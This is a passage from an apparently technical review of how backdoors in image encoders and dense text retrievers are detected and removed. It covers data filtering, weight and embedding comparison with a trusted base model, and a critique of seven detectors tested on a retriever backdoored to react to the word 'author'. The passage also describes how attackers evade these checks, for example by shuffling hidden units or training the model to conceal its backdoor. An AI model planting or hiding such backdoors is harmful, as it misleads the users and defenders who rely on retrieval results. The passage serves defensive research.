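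Li, Pang and colleagues gave activation clustering the labels, but it still pointed to the wrong class, because the target class had a lower silhouette score than at least one clean class. Discarding images with low-confidence predictions didn't work either, because confidence was much the same for poisoned and clean images. Training a new classifier on a different dataset left accuracy on triggered images 23 to 44 points below accuracy on clean ones. A form of pruning that needs no data did better, cutting attack success to 14.3% with 80.4% accuracy.

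They did not test spectral signatures. The method looks for the same kind of separation, so the overlap gives little reason to expect success.

The amount of overlap also varies between attacks. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked two attacks with fixed triggers during SimCLR training on CIFAR-10. The average embedding of triggered images did not come close to that of the target class in either attack. They attribute this to the part of contrastive training that pushes different images apart. Their frequency-based attack succeeded on only 32% of images, compared with 98% for a similar attack in Li, Pang and colleagues' study, so overlap may be greatest where the backdoor works best. Both studies used image models, and neither measured how much poisoned and clean text overlaps in a retriever.

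### Ten planted snippets among 22,000

Li, Lin and colleagues ran the closest test on text, using a code retriever they had backdoored. They planted ten insecure snippets in a collection of about 22,000 and tried three detectors on backdoors triggered by three different words in the request.

| Word in the request | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "given" | 65% | 0% | 65% |
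| "file" | 55% | 0% | 70% |
| "get" | 75% | 0% | 55% |

The figures are recall, the share of planted snippets that the detector flagged. Each is an average over two settings, so 65% presumably means 13 snippets out of 20. On two older attacks, activation clustering flagged 61% to 95% of the planted snippets, and spectral signatures flagged 2% to 15%. Those attacks used more planted snippets because Li, Lin and colleagues kept adding them until the snippets reached the top ten about as often as in the newer attack.

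They don't report how many clean snippets each detector flagged, and recall means little without that number. Flagging 65% of the collection at random would give an average recall of 65%. If activation clustering split this collection as it split Chen and colleagues' clean classes, the smaller cluster would contain 30% to 50% of it, or roughly 6,700 to 11,000 snippets. Deleting that many snippets at random would catch 6 to 10 of the 20 planted ones, so finding 13 would beat chance, but it would require deleting thousands of clean snippets.

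KillBadCode shows how misleading recall can be. It looks for tokens that are unusual under a simple statistical model of code and deletes every snippet that contains one. None of the tokens it flagged was a trigger, and it flagged the same tokens in a collection with no planted snippets. It deleted planted snippets only because they happened to contain those tokens. If the tokens are as common in clean snippets as in planted ones, it also deleted more than half of the clean collection.

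The zeros for spectral signatures are hard to compare with the other columns. Under the usual rule, a defender expecting ten planted snippets would remove 15, while activation clustering could remove thousands. With so few planted snippets, Tran and colleagues' condition would also require a gap of about 115σ.

Even a perfect result on the documents would leave the backdoor in the retriever's weights, where it would favour any snippets planted later.

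### Filtering by density

Poisoned examples can be unusual without being far from clean ones. Li, Pang and colleagues noticed that triggered images lay much closer to one another than clean images of any class did, even where the triggered images overlapped with the target class. They therefore tried DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, on the training set's embeddings. They removed the densest clusters and retrained the encoder.

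| Poisoned share of CIFAR-10 | Minimum cluster size | Poisoned images caught | Clean images removed | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 100 | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 59.8% |

(The number left follows from the share caught and the 50,000 training images.) Catching 97.8% of the poison left three times as many poisoned images as catching 96.6%, and a much stronger backdoor. Le and colleagues found something similar with spectral signatures. Across their settings, how well the cleaning worked had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the share of the remaining data that was clean, but only 0.31 with recall.

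OPTICS, a density method, caught 99.6% of the poison with no false alarms at the 1% rate. It took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN.

*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) moves the filtering into training. After each epoch, it finds the distance $d_k$ from every embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and uses $1/d_k$ as the local density. It takes the densest points as candidates. Some will be clean images that happen to be alike, so DIFT compares each candidate with ten trusted clean images per class and keeps as suspects only those far from every class. It repeats this over several epochs until the set of suspects settles, then adds other images that lie close to them.

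DIFT next fine-tunes the encoder on the $n$ suspects to push their embeddings $z_i$ apart, minimising (apart from a small constant for numerical stability)

$$-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\lVert z_i\rVert^2$$

The second term stops the vectors from growing without limit. Training then continues on the remaining data. Without this fine-tuning, attack success on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR was still 86.4%.

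The full DIFT method reduced attack success to 2.0%, from 99.0% with no defence. Across three datasets and three contrastive methods, DIFT left attack success between 0% and 5.3% and lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 points. Zhu and colleagues compare this with DBSCAN filtering and retraining, which left attack success at 47.4% in the SimCLR test. Li, Pang and colleagues got a similar result with a minimum cluster size of 100, but their better setting left 13.3%, so the comparison probably overstates DIFT's advantage.

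The check against trusted images is also hard to reconcile with the entanglement results. It works only if poisoned embeddings are far from the clean images of every class, including the target. Zhu and colleagues show that this was true in a SimCLR model trained on CIFAR-10, but an attack with more overlap could cause DIFT to discard suspects that are actually poisoned.

For text, a defender would need a substitute for the ten images per class, perhaps a few trusted passages on each topic. The density measure also needs enough poisoned examples. If there are only ten and $k$ is 20, each one's twentieth neighbour must be a clean example, so the cluster may not look dense. An untargeted backdoor that scatters its triggered queries would not produce a dense cluster.

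DIFT could still suit a team that trains its own retriever on data collected from the web. It can't help someone who has downloaded a finished checkpoint without its training data, and Zhu and colleagues leave to future work the case where an attacker implants a backdoor after training.

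## Comparing a suspect checkpoint with a trusted one

Someone who downloads a finished retriever often knows which public model it came from. The bge-m3 fine-tunes that Dai and colleagues counted, for example, came from the original bge-m3, which anyone can download. A defender who trusts the original can subtract its weights from the suspect's, or run both models on the same inputs and compare the embeddings.

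### Subtracting the weights

For each weight matrix $W_l$ in layer $l$, the defender computes the difference $\Delta W_l=W_l^{\text{suspect}}-W_l^{\text{base}}$ and its relative size:

$$r_l=\frac{\lVert\Delta W_l\rVert_F}{\lVert W_l^{\text{base}}\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $r_l$ is zero, the publisher did not change that matrix. A nonzero value is hard to interpret, because honest fine-tuning also changes weights throughout a model. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports that training language models to solve school maths problems changed 15% of parameters by more than 10⁻⁶ in Qwen3-8B-Base, 28% in Llama-3.1-8B and 31% in Mistral-7B.

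Uneven change across layers isn't suspicious either, because a layer that changed a lot may be where the model learned its task. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that the layers nearest the output have to change most. *LayerNorm* (2024) found that, in BERT-large, the largest changes were in a small component that rescales each layer's output. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that the amount of change about 60% of the way through a network correlated with the change in accuracy.

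Checking which words the changes affect is more informative. A trigger word should appear far more often in poisoned training data than in ordinary text, so training should move its word embedding unusually far. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the distance each word's embedding moved by the logarithm of the word's frequency in ordinary text (with a minimum frequency of 20). In a backdoored film-review classifier, the trigger word scored 0.435 and other words scored below 0.1. A harmless word can also stand out, as "plaintiff" might in a legal retriever, because it is more common in the training data than in ordinary text. An attacker can also avoid this check by leaving the word embeddings unchanged.

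Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger in the early layers instead. The method takes the vector $x_l(k)$ that token $k$ has on reaching layer $l$ of the base model, and measures how strongly the weight change acts on it:

$$\sigma_l(k)=\lVert\Delta W_l\,x_l(k)\rVert,\qquad z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Here $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement across clean fine-tunes of the same base. Suppose "court" has a raw score of 0.9, with a clean mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while "kindly" has a raw score of 0.5, with a clean mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The raw score is higher for "court", but $z$ is 1 for "court" and 6 for "kindly". This correction matters because the raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

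The highest-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted in two small text-generating models. An attacker who trained the model to keep the trigger's raw score low evaded the method without weakening the backdoor. Retrievers have similar matrices, so the method could work on them too, but it needs at least five clean fine-tuned models besides the reference. The hundreds of bge-m3 variants are an obvious place to look for these, but no one has vetted them.

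Finding the trigger word by comparing weights doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with the original. When the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, one of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens. It ranked the trigger just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The weights show which words a model has learned to recognise, so the defender still has to insert each candidate into queries and check how the results change.

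Subtraction also requires the two models to store their weights in the same order. An attacker can shuffle the hidden units within a layer, along with their connecting weights, without changing the model's outputs. The defender would then subtract unrelated weights. Such shuffling hid the backdoors from Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight-based methods.

### The singular-value test in DisarmRAG

Dai and colleagues checked whether a defender could find their backdoor in the weights of Contriever, a public retriever. Earlier work on language models had found that a backdoor can change a matrix's singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along its main directions. Dai and colleagues computed two summaries:

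$$\text{sharpness}=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_i\sigma_i},\qquad \text{cumE}(r)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

Both measures rise if a few directions come to dominate. The test compared the backdoored model with the original and with Contriever-MS, a clean fine-tune for web search. It assumed that the defender already knew which layers to inspect.

| Average over the edited layers | Contriever | Contriever-MS | Backdoored Contriever |
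|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| cumE(4) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| cumE(8) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| cumE(32) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The whole distributions of singular values were almost identical too. The backdoored model's Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ from the original and 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ from Contriever-MS.

This rules out one test, but it says little about subtraction, because singular values ignore direction. Take these two matrices:

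$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$W$ and $W'$ both have singular values 3 and 1, which give a sharpness of 0.75 and a cumE(1) of 0.9. But $W$ sends the input (1, 0) to (3, 0), while $W'$ sends it to (0, 3). Their difference has a Frobenius norm of 4.47, larger than the 3.16 of $W$ itself. A small edit can also be hidden by the much larger weights that came from the base model. Dai and colleagues report no test on the difference between the two models. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would at least have shown which layers they had edited, although many honest developers also train only some of a model's layers.

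### Translating one model's embeddings into the other's

Comparing outputs works even if the two models have different architectures. The defender can't simply take the cosine between their vectors, because each model has its own coordinates. Unnervik, Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, solve this for face recognition by fitting a linear map. If $e_{\text{prb}}$ is one model's embedding of an image and $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the other's, the translated vector and the agreement score are

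$$e_{\text{trs}}=We_{\text{prb}}+c,\qquad s=\frac{e_{\text{trs}}\cdot e_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert e_{\text{trs}}\rVert\,\lVert e_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

They choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ to maximize $s$ on clean images. This took about 13,000 unlabelled photographs and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card. They then set a threshold so that a chosen share of clean images score below it, and flag any new image that scores below it.

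If the vectors have length 1 and the same number of coordinates, a rotation can replace the trained map. The defender adds up the products $e_{\text{ref}}e_{\text{prb}}^{\top}$ over the clean inputs, factors the sum as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ by singular value decomposition, and uses $UV^{\top}$. (Unnervik and colleagues print the product in the opposite order, which gives the reverse map for column vectors. They also exclude mirror images, which preserve cosines and so would do no harm here.)

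In this invented text example, the suspect is a legal-domain fine-tune of a trusted base model. The defender fits the rotation using the first three queries, which are clean.

| Query | Base | Suspect | Suspect, translated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the town rebuild the bridge? | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Which river does it cross? | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
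| Who paid for the work? | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.96 |
| Kindly, when did the town rebuild the bridge? | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.54 |
| Is consideration needed for a contract? | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.96, −0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.60 |

The products for the first three queries add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1.96\\-0.96&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so}\qquad UV^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

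The rotation turns $(x,y)$ into $(y,-x)$. Without it, the two models' vectors for the bridge question have a cosine of 0, although the models agree. With the rotation, adding "kindly" lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.54, which exposes the trigger. But the contract question scores almost as low, because the suspect has learned that "consideration" has a special meaning in law. A defender would have to read the flagged queries to tell the two cases apart.

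A real test needs far more clean queries. With 1,024 coordinates, each query gives 1,024 equations, and $W$ and $c$ together have 1,024 × 1,025 unknowns. A map fitted to 1,025 queries or fewer could match them exactly even if the models had little in common, so the defender should set the threshold on queries left out of the fitting.

A linear map may work between a base model and its fine-tune, because *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that even the higher layers, which change most, kept a correlation above 0.5 with the original.

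### What happens when both models have backdoors

Unnervik and colleagues tested their method on two face recognition models, FaceNet and InsightFace. Each backdoor made FaceNet mistake one particular person for another when a large checkerboard or a small square appeared on the face. The table gives the share of triggered images that the pair of models missed.

| Reference model | Translated model | Large pattern, 1% of clean images flagged | Large, 5% flagged | Small pattern, 1% flagged | Small, 5% flagged |
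|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 1.5% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean FaceNet | 0.6% | 0.0% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 49.3% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 6.6% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | InsightFace | 36.6% | 1.9% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 31.2% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

The last row shows that the method can work without any clean model. The two FaceNets had different backdoors, so a trigger for one made the pair disagree. When both models are backdoored, a low score doesn't show which one's backdoor was triggered. If the same trigger made both models confuse the same two people, they would agree and the method would fail.

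The 5% threshold is less useful than its results suggest, since it also flagged 13% to 31% of the images with a pattern when both models were clean. This is presumably because covering part of a face confuses any model. The 1% threshold flagged at most 4.2% of these images on clean pairs, but missed an average of 22% on pairs with a backdoor. If 8 of 1,000 inputs contained a trigger, this threshold would produce about six correct alarms and ten false ones.

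Pairs of FaceNets did better at the 1% threshold than pairs with different architectures, perhaps because the linear map between them was more accurate. That would favour using the suspect's own base model as the reference.

### Comparing many models at once

*EmInspector* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looks for backdoors without a trusted reference. It protects federated training, in which a server sends an image encoder to many participants, each trains it on private images, and the server averages the results. Some participants may return backdoored copies.

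One might expect those copies to stand out, but Qian and colleagues found the opposite. Attackers pull their models towards the same target and also keep clean embeddings close to those of the same original encoder. As a result, the backdoored models give nearly the same embedding for an ordinary image, while honest models vary because they trained on different data. For each inspection image $x$, EmInspector adds up model $i$'s similarity to all the others:

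$$d_i(x)=\sum_{j\ne i}\cos\big(f_i(x),f_j(x)\big)$$

The model gains a point if $d_i(x)$ is at least as large as both the mean and the median over all models, and otherwise loses one. The server discards models whose final score is above zero.

When attackers controlled 20% of the participants on CIFAR-10, EmInspector reduced the attack success rate from 96.9% to 17.7%, compared with 13.0% before the attack began. FLTrust, which excludes models that diverge too far from a trusted server model, left the rate at 99.5%. Ten inspection images were enough for EmInspector on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and none had to contain a trigger.

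The scores are only meaningful within a large group of models. With two models, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the same number, so both models gain a point on every image and the server discards both. EmInspector also assumes that most models are clean, and it flags some even if all of them are. It caught every backdoored model in tests with 10% to 40% of participants malicious, but flagged 35% of clean models when there was no attacker. Discarding those models barely affected the accuracy of the averaged encoder, but the same error rate in screening published checkpoints would reject about a third of the clean ones.

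The many fine-tunes of bge-m3 are not a suitable group because their publishers trained them for different languages and subjects. A lone attacker's model would have no similar copies to cluster with, and a model close to all the others might just have had very little fine-tuning.

### Test inputs without the trigger

EmInspector works on clean images because the attacks it was tested on also shifted clean embeddings, but other backdoors may not shift them. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised their backdoored models for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. Methods that compared activations or output probabilities on ordinary text then ranked the backdoor's target word far lower, while their strongest weight-based method was mostly unaffected. Similarly, a suspect retriever could match a trusted one on every test query if none contained the trigger.

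A larger test set helps detect common triggers. "Author" occurs in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions, so a random sample of 100 has a 45% chance of containing none, and a sample of 500 has a 2% chance. For rarer triggers, the defender could insert each word in a vocabulary of 30,000 into ten queries and see which words move the suspect's embeddings much further than the reference's. That takes 300,000 encodings per model, which is feasible, but it covers only single words. Xu and colleagues instead use optimisation to search for such inputs, and their method also needs a clean reference retriever.

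### When the reference may be compromised

A fine-tune may inherit a backdoor from its base model. The backdoor that Zhao and colleagues planted in a bge model survived fine-tuning for ten classification tasks. If the backdoor is inherited, subtracting one model's weights from the other's would cancel much of the evidence, and the two models' outputs would agree on triggered inputs because both models would respond to the trigger.

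An attacker could also supply the reference. A model page might link to a doctored copy of the base and give a checksum that matches it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a hash from the same untrusted source shows only that the download matches what that source supplied. The defender should get the base from its original publisher and check it against a signature or a hash obtained through a trusted channel. This check proves only where the file came from, and an authentic file still contains the backdoor if the publisher trained on poisoned web data.

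A model from another publisher, trained on different data, is less likely to share the suspect's backdoor. Its outputs will also differ from the suspect's more often for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, so the defender has to accept more false alarms or miss more triggers, as happened with the pairs of FaceNet and InsightFace models. A defender with enough computing time could compare the suspect with both its base model and the unrelated model, since the second comparison might still reveal a backdoor inherited from the base.

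## Testing seven detectors on a backdoored retriever

Xu and colleagues adapted seven detectors to search queries and ran them all on the same backdoored retriever, so the results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. The retriever was the E5 model from *Agentic-R* (2026), which was built by further contrastive training of the public e5-base-v2 on data generated by a search agent. Xu and colleagues made two backdoored copies that respond to the word "author". The untargeted copy replaces useful passages with barely relevant ones, and the targeted copy returns the page about Pavia Cathedral. About 9% of each copy's training data was poisoned. The main results here are from before Xu and colleagues tried to hide the backdoors.

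### The questions

The main test set is 1,000 unaltered questions from the MuSiQue validation split. The 30 that contain "author" as a separate word count as triggered, and the other 970 count as clean. The detectors do not use these labels, which serve only to compute the AUROC afterwards. Xu and colleagues also ran three of the detectors on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, eight of which contain the word.

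Each run draws 128 of the 1,000 questions at random for fitting and computes the AUROC on the other 872. Most detectors had 200 runs. On MuSiQue, the fitting set has about 4 triggered questions on average and the scoring set has about 26. On TriviaQA, the averages are 1 and 7, and about a third of draws leave the fitting set with no triggered questions.

### How each detector scores a question

Activation clustering splits the fitting questions into two clusters, using at most 50 dimensions, and treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. A question's score is its distance from the centre of the larger cluster minus its distance from the centre of the smaller one. Spectral signatures uses Tran and colleagues' scoring rule, with the direction computed from the fitting questions. Both detectors pool all the questions because there are no classes.

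The detectors labelled Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO use trigger inversion. They search for one adjustable word embedding $u$ that, placed in front of a question, moves the suspect retriever's vector far and a clean reference's vector only a little. If $R(x)$ is the vector for question $x$, the movement is

$$D(x,u)=1-\cos\big(R(x),R(x\oplus u)\big)$$

and the search minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{suspect}}(x,u)-0.5\,D_{\text{reference}}(x,u)\big]+0.01\,\Omega(u)$$

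where $\Omega$ keeps $u$ about as long as an ordinary word embedding. A question's score is the highest cosine similarity between $u$ and any of its tokens, so a question containing "author" should score high if the search found something close to that word.

The factor of 0.5 is a weakness because the search would rank some strong topic words above a prefix that affects only the suspect. A prefix that moves the suspect by 0.4 and the reference by 0 scores 0.40, while a topic word that moves both by 0.9 scores 0.45. However, the reference appears to be the retriever Xu and colleagues started with before they backdoored it, which is the best reference a defender could have.

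The two labels refer to the same method, with the same objective and scoring; Xu and colleagues only recorded the runs separately. Neither version includes the original scanner's test of a whole model, so the results are weak evidence of how Neural Cleanse or PICCOLO would perform if adapted more fully.

Top-K instability needs only the identities of the returned documents. It inserts each of eight ordinary words, such as "please" and "fact", into the question and compares the top three documents before and after. If $S$ is the original set of documents and $S_k$ the set after edit $k$, the score is

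$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\left(1-\frac{|S\cap S_k|}{|S\cup S_k|}\right)$$

An edit that replaces one of the three documents adds 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 to the sum, and an edit that replaces all three adds 1.

The original RAP detector, from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, protects one label of a text classifier, such as "positive". The defender trains an extra word that lowers the probability of that label when added to clean text but hardly changes it when a trigger is present. On film, restaurant and product reviews, it missed at most 1.35% of triggered texts while rejecting about 1% of clean ones. A retriever has no label to protect, so Xu and colleagues' version trains nothing. It inserts the same eight words as the top-K test, averages how far the query vector moves, and scores the question by how far that average $v$ lies from the typical value:

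$$Z(v)=\frac{|v-\mathrm{median}(v)|}{\mathrm{median}_j\,|v_j-\mathrm{median}(v)|}$$

STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends other pictures into an incoming image and flags the image if the predicted class stays the same. When set to reject 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. The retrieval version joins the first half of a question to the second halves of eight others and pools the top three documents for each combined question. It then applies $Z$ to the pool's entropy, $H=-\sum_d p_d\log p_d$, where $p_d$ is document $d$'s share of the pool.

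If the Pavia page appears in all eight lists and every other document appears only once, the entropy is 2.48, compared with 3.18 if all 24 documents are different. That is a modest drop even for a backdoor that works every time, and it disappears if "author" is in the second half of the question, because none of the eight mixtures keeps the word. Yang and colleagues had noticed the same problem when they ran a text version of STRIP on reviews with a single trigger word.

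### Results on MuSiQue

The two "distance" columns give the AUROC's average distance from 50%, in percentage points. The last column gives the average AUROC itself. For MuSiQue, Xu and colleagues report that average only for the targeted backdoor.

| Detector | What it needs | Distance, untargeted | Distance, targeted | Mean AUROC, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Query vectors | 46.5 | 40.4 | 82.3% |
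| Top-K instability | Identities of the top documents | 44.6 | 34.0 | 16.1% |
| Activation clustering | Query vectors | 41.2 | 35.3 | 68.1% |
| "PICCOLO" inversion | Gradients, clean reference | 40.0 | 26.7 | 67.7% |
| "Neural Cleanse" inversion | Gradients, clean reference | 38.2 | 25.0 | 64.3% |
| STRIP version | Identities of the top documents | 20.6 | 22.3 | 72.3% |
| RAP version | Query vectors | 11.4 | 6.3 | 43.7% |

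The untargeted backdoor gives the larger distance for every detector except STRIP. One would expect the reverse, since only the targeted backdoor sends triggered queries to a common destination. The untargeted backdoor's triggered queries may have clustered by accident, but Xu and colleagues don't report how tightly the triggered vectors cluster. They also ran the detectors on only one model of each kind, so the difference could also come from chance variation in training.

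The top-K test does nearly as well as spectral signatures and needs far less access. A user of a remote search service could run it with nine searches per question, without seeing any vectors. But the test conditions probably made the targeted backdoor easier to detect. To save computation, Xu and colleagues searched the passages that came with the questions plus the first 50,000 passages of the Wikipedia corpus, which include the Pavia page, document number 4. A random sample of the corpus would probably have left that page out.

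### Which end of the ranking to flag

An AUROC's distance from 50% doesn't show whether triggered questions score high or low. For the targeted backdoor, the top-K AUROC is 16.1%, so questions containing "author" have unusually stable results, presumably because the Pavia page keeps its place whatever the edit. A defender who flagged the least stable questions would miss nearly all of them. For the untargeted backdoor, the distance of 44.6 points could mean an AUROC of about 95% or about 5%. The defender could flag both ends of the ranking, but this would roughly double the false alarms at a given pair of cut-offs.

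The direction can also change from run to run. On TriviaQA, activation clustering has a mean AUROC of 70.0% against the untargeted backdoor, 20 points above chance, but its average distance from chance is 32.5 points. These two figures would be equal if every run scored at least 50%, so some runs must have scored below 50%. For example, four runs at 82.5% and one at 17.5% would have a mean of 69.5% and an average distance of 32.5 points.

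The same calculation works for the targeted backdoor on MuSiQue. If all of a detector's runs were equally far from 50%, about 24% of runs would have pointed the wrong way for clustering, 21% for "Neural Cleanse", 17% for "PICCOLO" and 10% for spectral signatures. The three detectors that edit the question show no sign of reversals, as expected, since only the choice of scoring questions varies between their runs.

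The reversals cast doubt on whether k-means isolated the triggered questions. If it had put them in the smaller cluster, they would have scored high. In a reversed run they were in the larger cluster, so k-means probably split the questions by ordinary subject, with the "author" questions mostly on one side. In the TriviaQA runs with no triggered question in the fitting set, k-means formed the clusters from clean questions alone.

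### How large a distance noise produces

A detector that assigns random scores has an AUROC of 50% on average, but each run lands somewhat above or below, so its average distance is never zero. With $m$ triggered questions and $n$ clean ones, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,m\,n}}$$

For 26 triggered and 846 clean questions, the standard deviation under random scoring is 5.75 points. Values on a bell curve lie 0.80 standard deviations from the centre on average, so random scores would give an average distance of about 4.6 points. With the seven triggered questions in a typical TriviaQA run, the average distance would be about 8.7 points.

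RAP's 6.3 on the targeted backdoor is therefore close to what noise would give. Its 11.4 on the untargeted one is about two standard deviations from chance, which is weak evidence of a signal. The other detectors are far above 4.6.

That calculation treats every question's score as independent, which makes the detectors look better than they should. Questions containing "author" share a word and often a subject, so a detector with no information about the backdoor could still move them up or down the ranking together. In the extreme case, they all get the same score and act as a single question placed at random, and the expected distance is 25. The real figure for an uninformative detector must therefore lie between 4.6 and 25. The five best results on the untargeted backdoor exceed 25. On the targeted one, "PICCOLO" is just above 25 and "Neural Cleanse" is about equal to it. Both STRIP results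 are below 25.

Repeating the test 200 times doesn't solve the shortage of triggered questions, because every run draws on the same 30 (or the same eight). The repetitions show how much a detector depends on its fitting set, but not what would happen with other questions. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* gives a formula for the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample of positives and negatives. With ten positives and many negatives, an AUROC of 90% has a standard error of 6.5 points. For "Neural Cleanse", which had a mean AUROC of 90.2% on TriviaQA with about seven positives per run, the formula gives a standard error of 7.8 points. A range of two standard errors, calculated so that it can't exceed 100%, runs from about 61% to 98%.

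The test could have been larger, since *ConRAG* (2026) reports that MuSiQue's validation set has 2,417 answerable questions. If 3% of them contain "author", using them all would have given about 73 triggered questions and reduced the distance expected from independent noise to less than 3 points.

### From a good AUROC to useful alarms

Suppose a detector catches 90% of triggered questions and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 questions with 30 triggered, it raises 27 correct alarms and about 49 false ones, so only 36% of its alarms are correct. For 90% of its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.3%.

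Probably none of the seven detectors did even as well as the 90% and 5% in this example. If the scores of triggered and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width, those rates require an AUROC of about 98%. The best distance on MuSiQue, 46.5, corresponds to a mean AUROC of at most 96.5%, and it was that high only if the AUROC was above 50% in every run.

Blocking flagged queries would therefore reject more ordinary queries than triggered ones. The alarms are more useful to someone who reviews the flagged queries before deployment. In the example, "author" would appear in 36% of flagged queries but only 3% of all queries, which a simple word count would reveal.

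### Would a clean retriever give the same ranking?

The triggered questions in this test probably differ from the clean ones in subject as well as in their effect on the backdoor. *MuSiQue* (2021) builds each question by chaining simpler ones, and a question containing "author" is likely to ask about a book or a writer. A clean retriever trained to tell subjects apart might also rank such questions at one end.

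A clean model's vectors carry information about the individual words in its input. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) converted question vectors from a clean dense retriever into rankings of the whole vocabulary. Excluding very common words, 63% of the words that a question shared with its correct passage appeared in the top 20, compared with 16% before retrieval training. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used only a linear classifier to recover the subject, verb and object of simple sentences almost perfectly from the vectors of two ordinary embedding models.

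Neither result is conclusive. The linear classifiers learned from labelled examples, whereas a method like spectral signatures has to find the direction without labels. A clean vector can encode the word "author" even if that word doesn't define a cluster or the direction in which the vectors vary most.

Xu and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to run the same detectors on the original retriever with the same questions. This would have taken little extra work, since they already had the model. Some indirect evidence suggests that the backdoor contributes to the scores. When they trained the untargeted model further to hide its backdoor, the top-K distance fell from 44.6 to 14.7 on the same questions, so the topic of the questions can't explain all of the original figure. But we don't know whether a clean retriever would score 5 or 30.

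Khilar's work on language models shows how much such a control can matter, even for a detector that seems to work. The published version of one weight-based test had a low false-positive rate, but it was measured only on clean models trained with the same recipe. When Khilar tried six clean models with more varied training, the test flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run. For a retriever, one clean control would be a start, but clean models fine-tuned on other subjects and with other settings would show how much a harmless model's scores can vary.

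A defender with only the suspect model could instead compare words, using the same scores to rank questions containing "director", "river" or any other word that occurs about 30 times in the set. If those words also give distances near 40, the detector is mostly responding to subject matter. If the distance for "author" is very different from those for words of similar frequency, "author" deserves a closer look. This method needs no clean retriever and no guess about the trigger, but it can't test words missing from the questions, and no one seems to have tried it.

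A comparison like this is necessary because the detectors rank questions without determining whether the model has a backdoor. A defender can't compute the AUROC without knowing which questions contain the trigger. The inversion search comes closer to identifying a backdoor because its vector can be matched to real words, but Xu and colleagues don't list the words it recovered. The defender still has to test any suggested word in unrelated questions. The effect can be obvious. Xu and colleagues trained a version of the targeted model further to hide its backdoor, but adding "author" to a question about the tip of a shoelace still put an Italian cathedral at the top of the results in every round of searching.

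## Repairing with clean data by fine-tuning and pruning

A defender who can't rule out a backdoor in a checkpoint may still try to repair it. The two standard repairs don't require knowing the trigger. One is fine-tuning on clean pairs, in the hope that the model forgets the backdoor. The other is pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean inputs don't use.

### Why these repairs should work

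Fine-tuning changes the weights, and nothing in clean data reinforces the backdoor. Networks often lose abilities that later training doesn't use, so the link between trigger and target may fade too.

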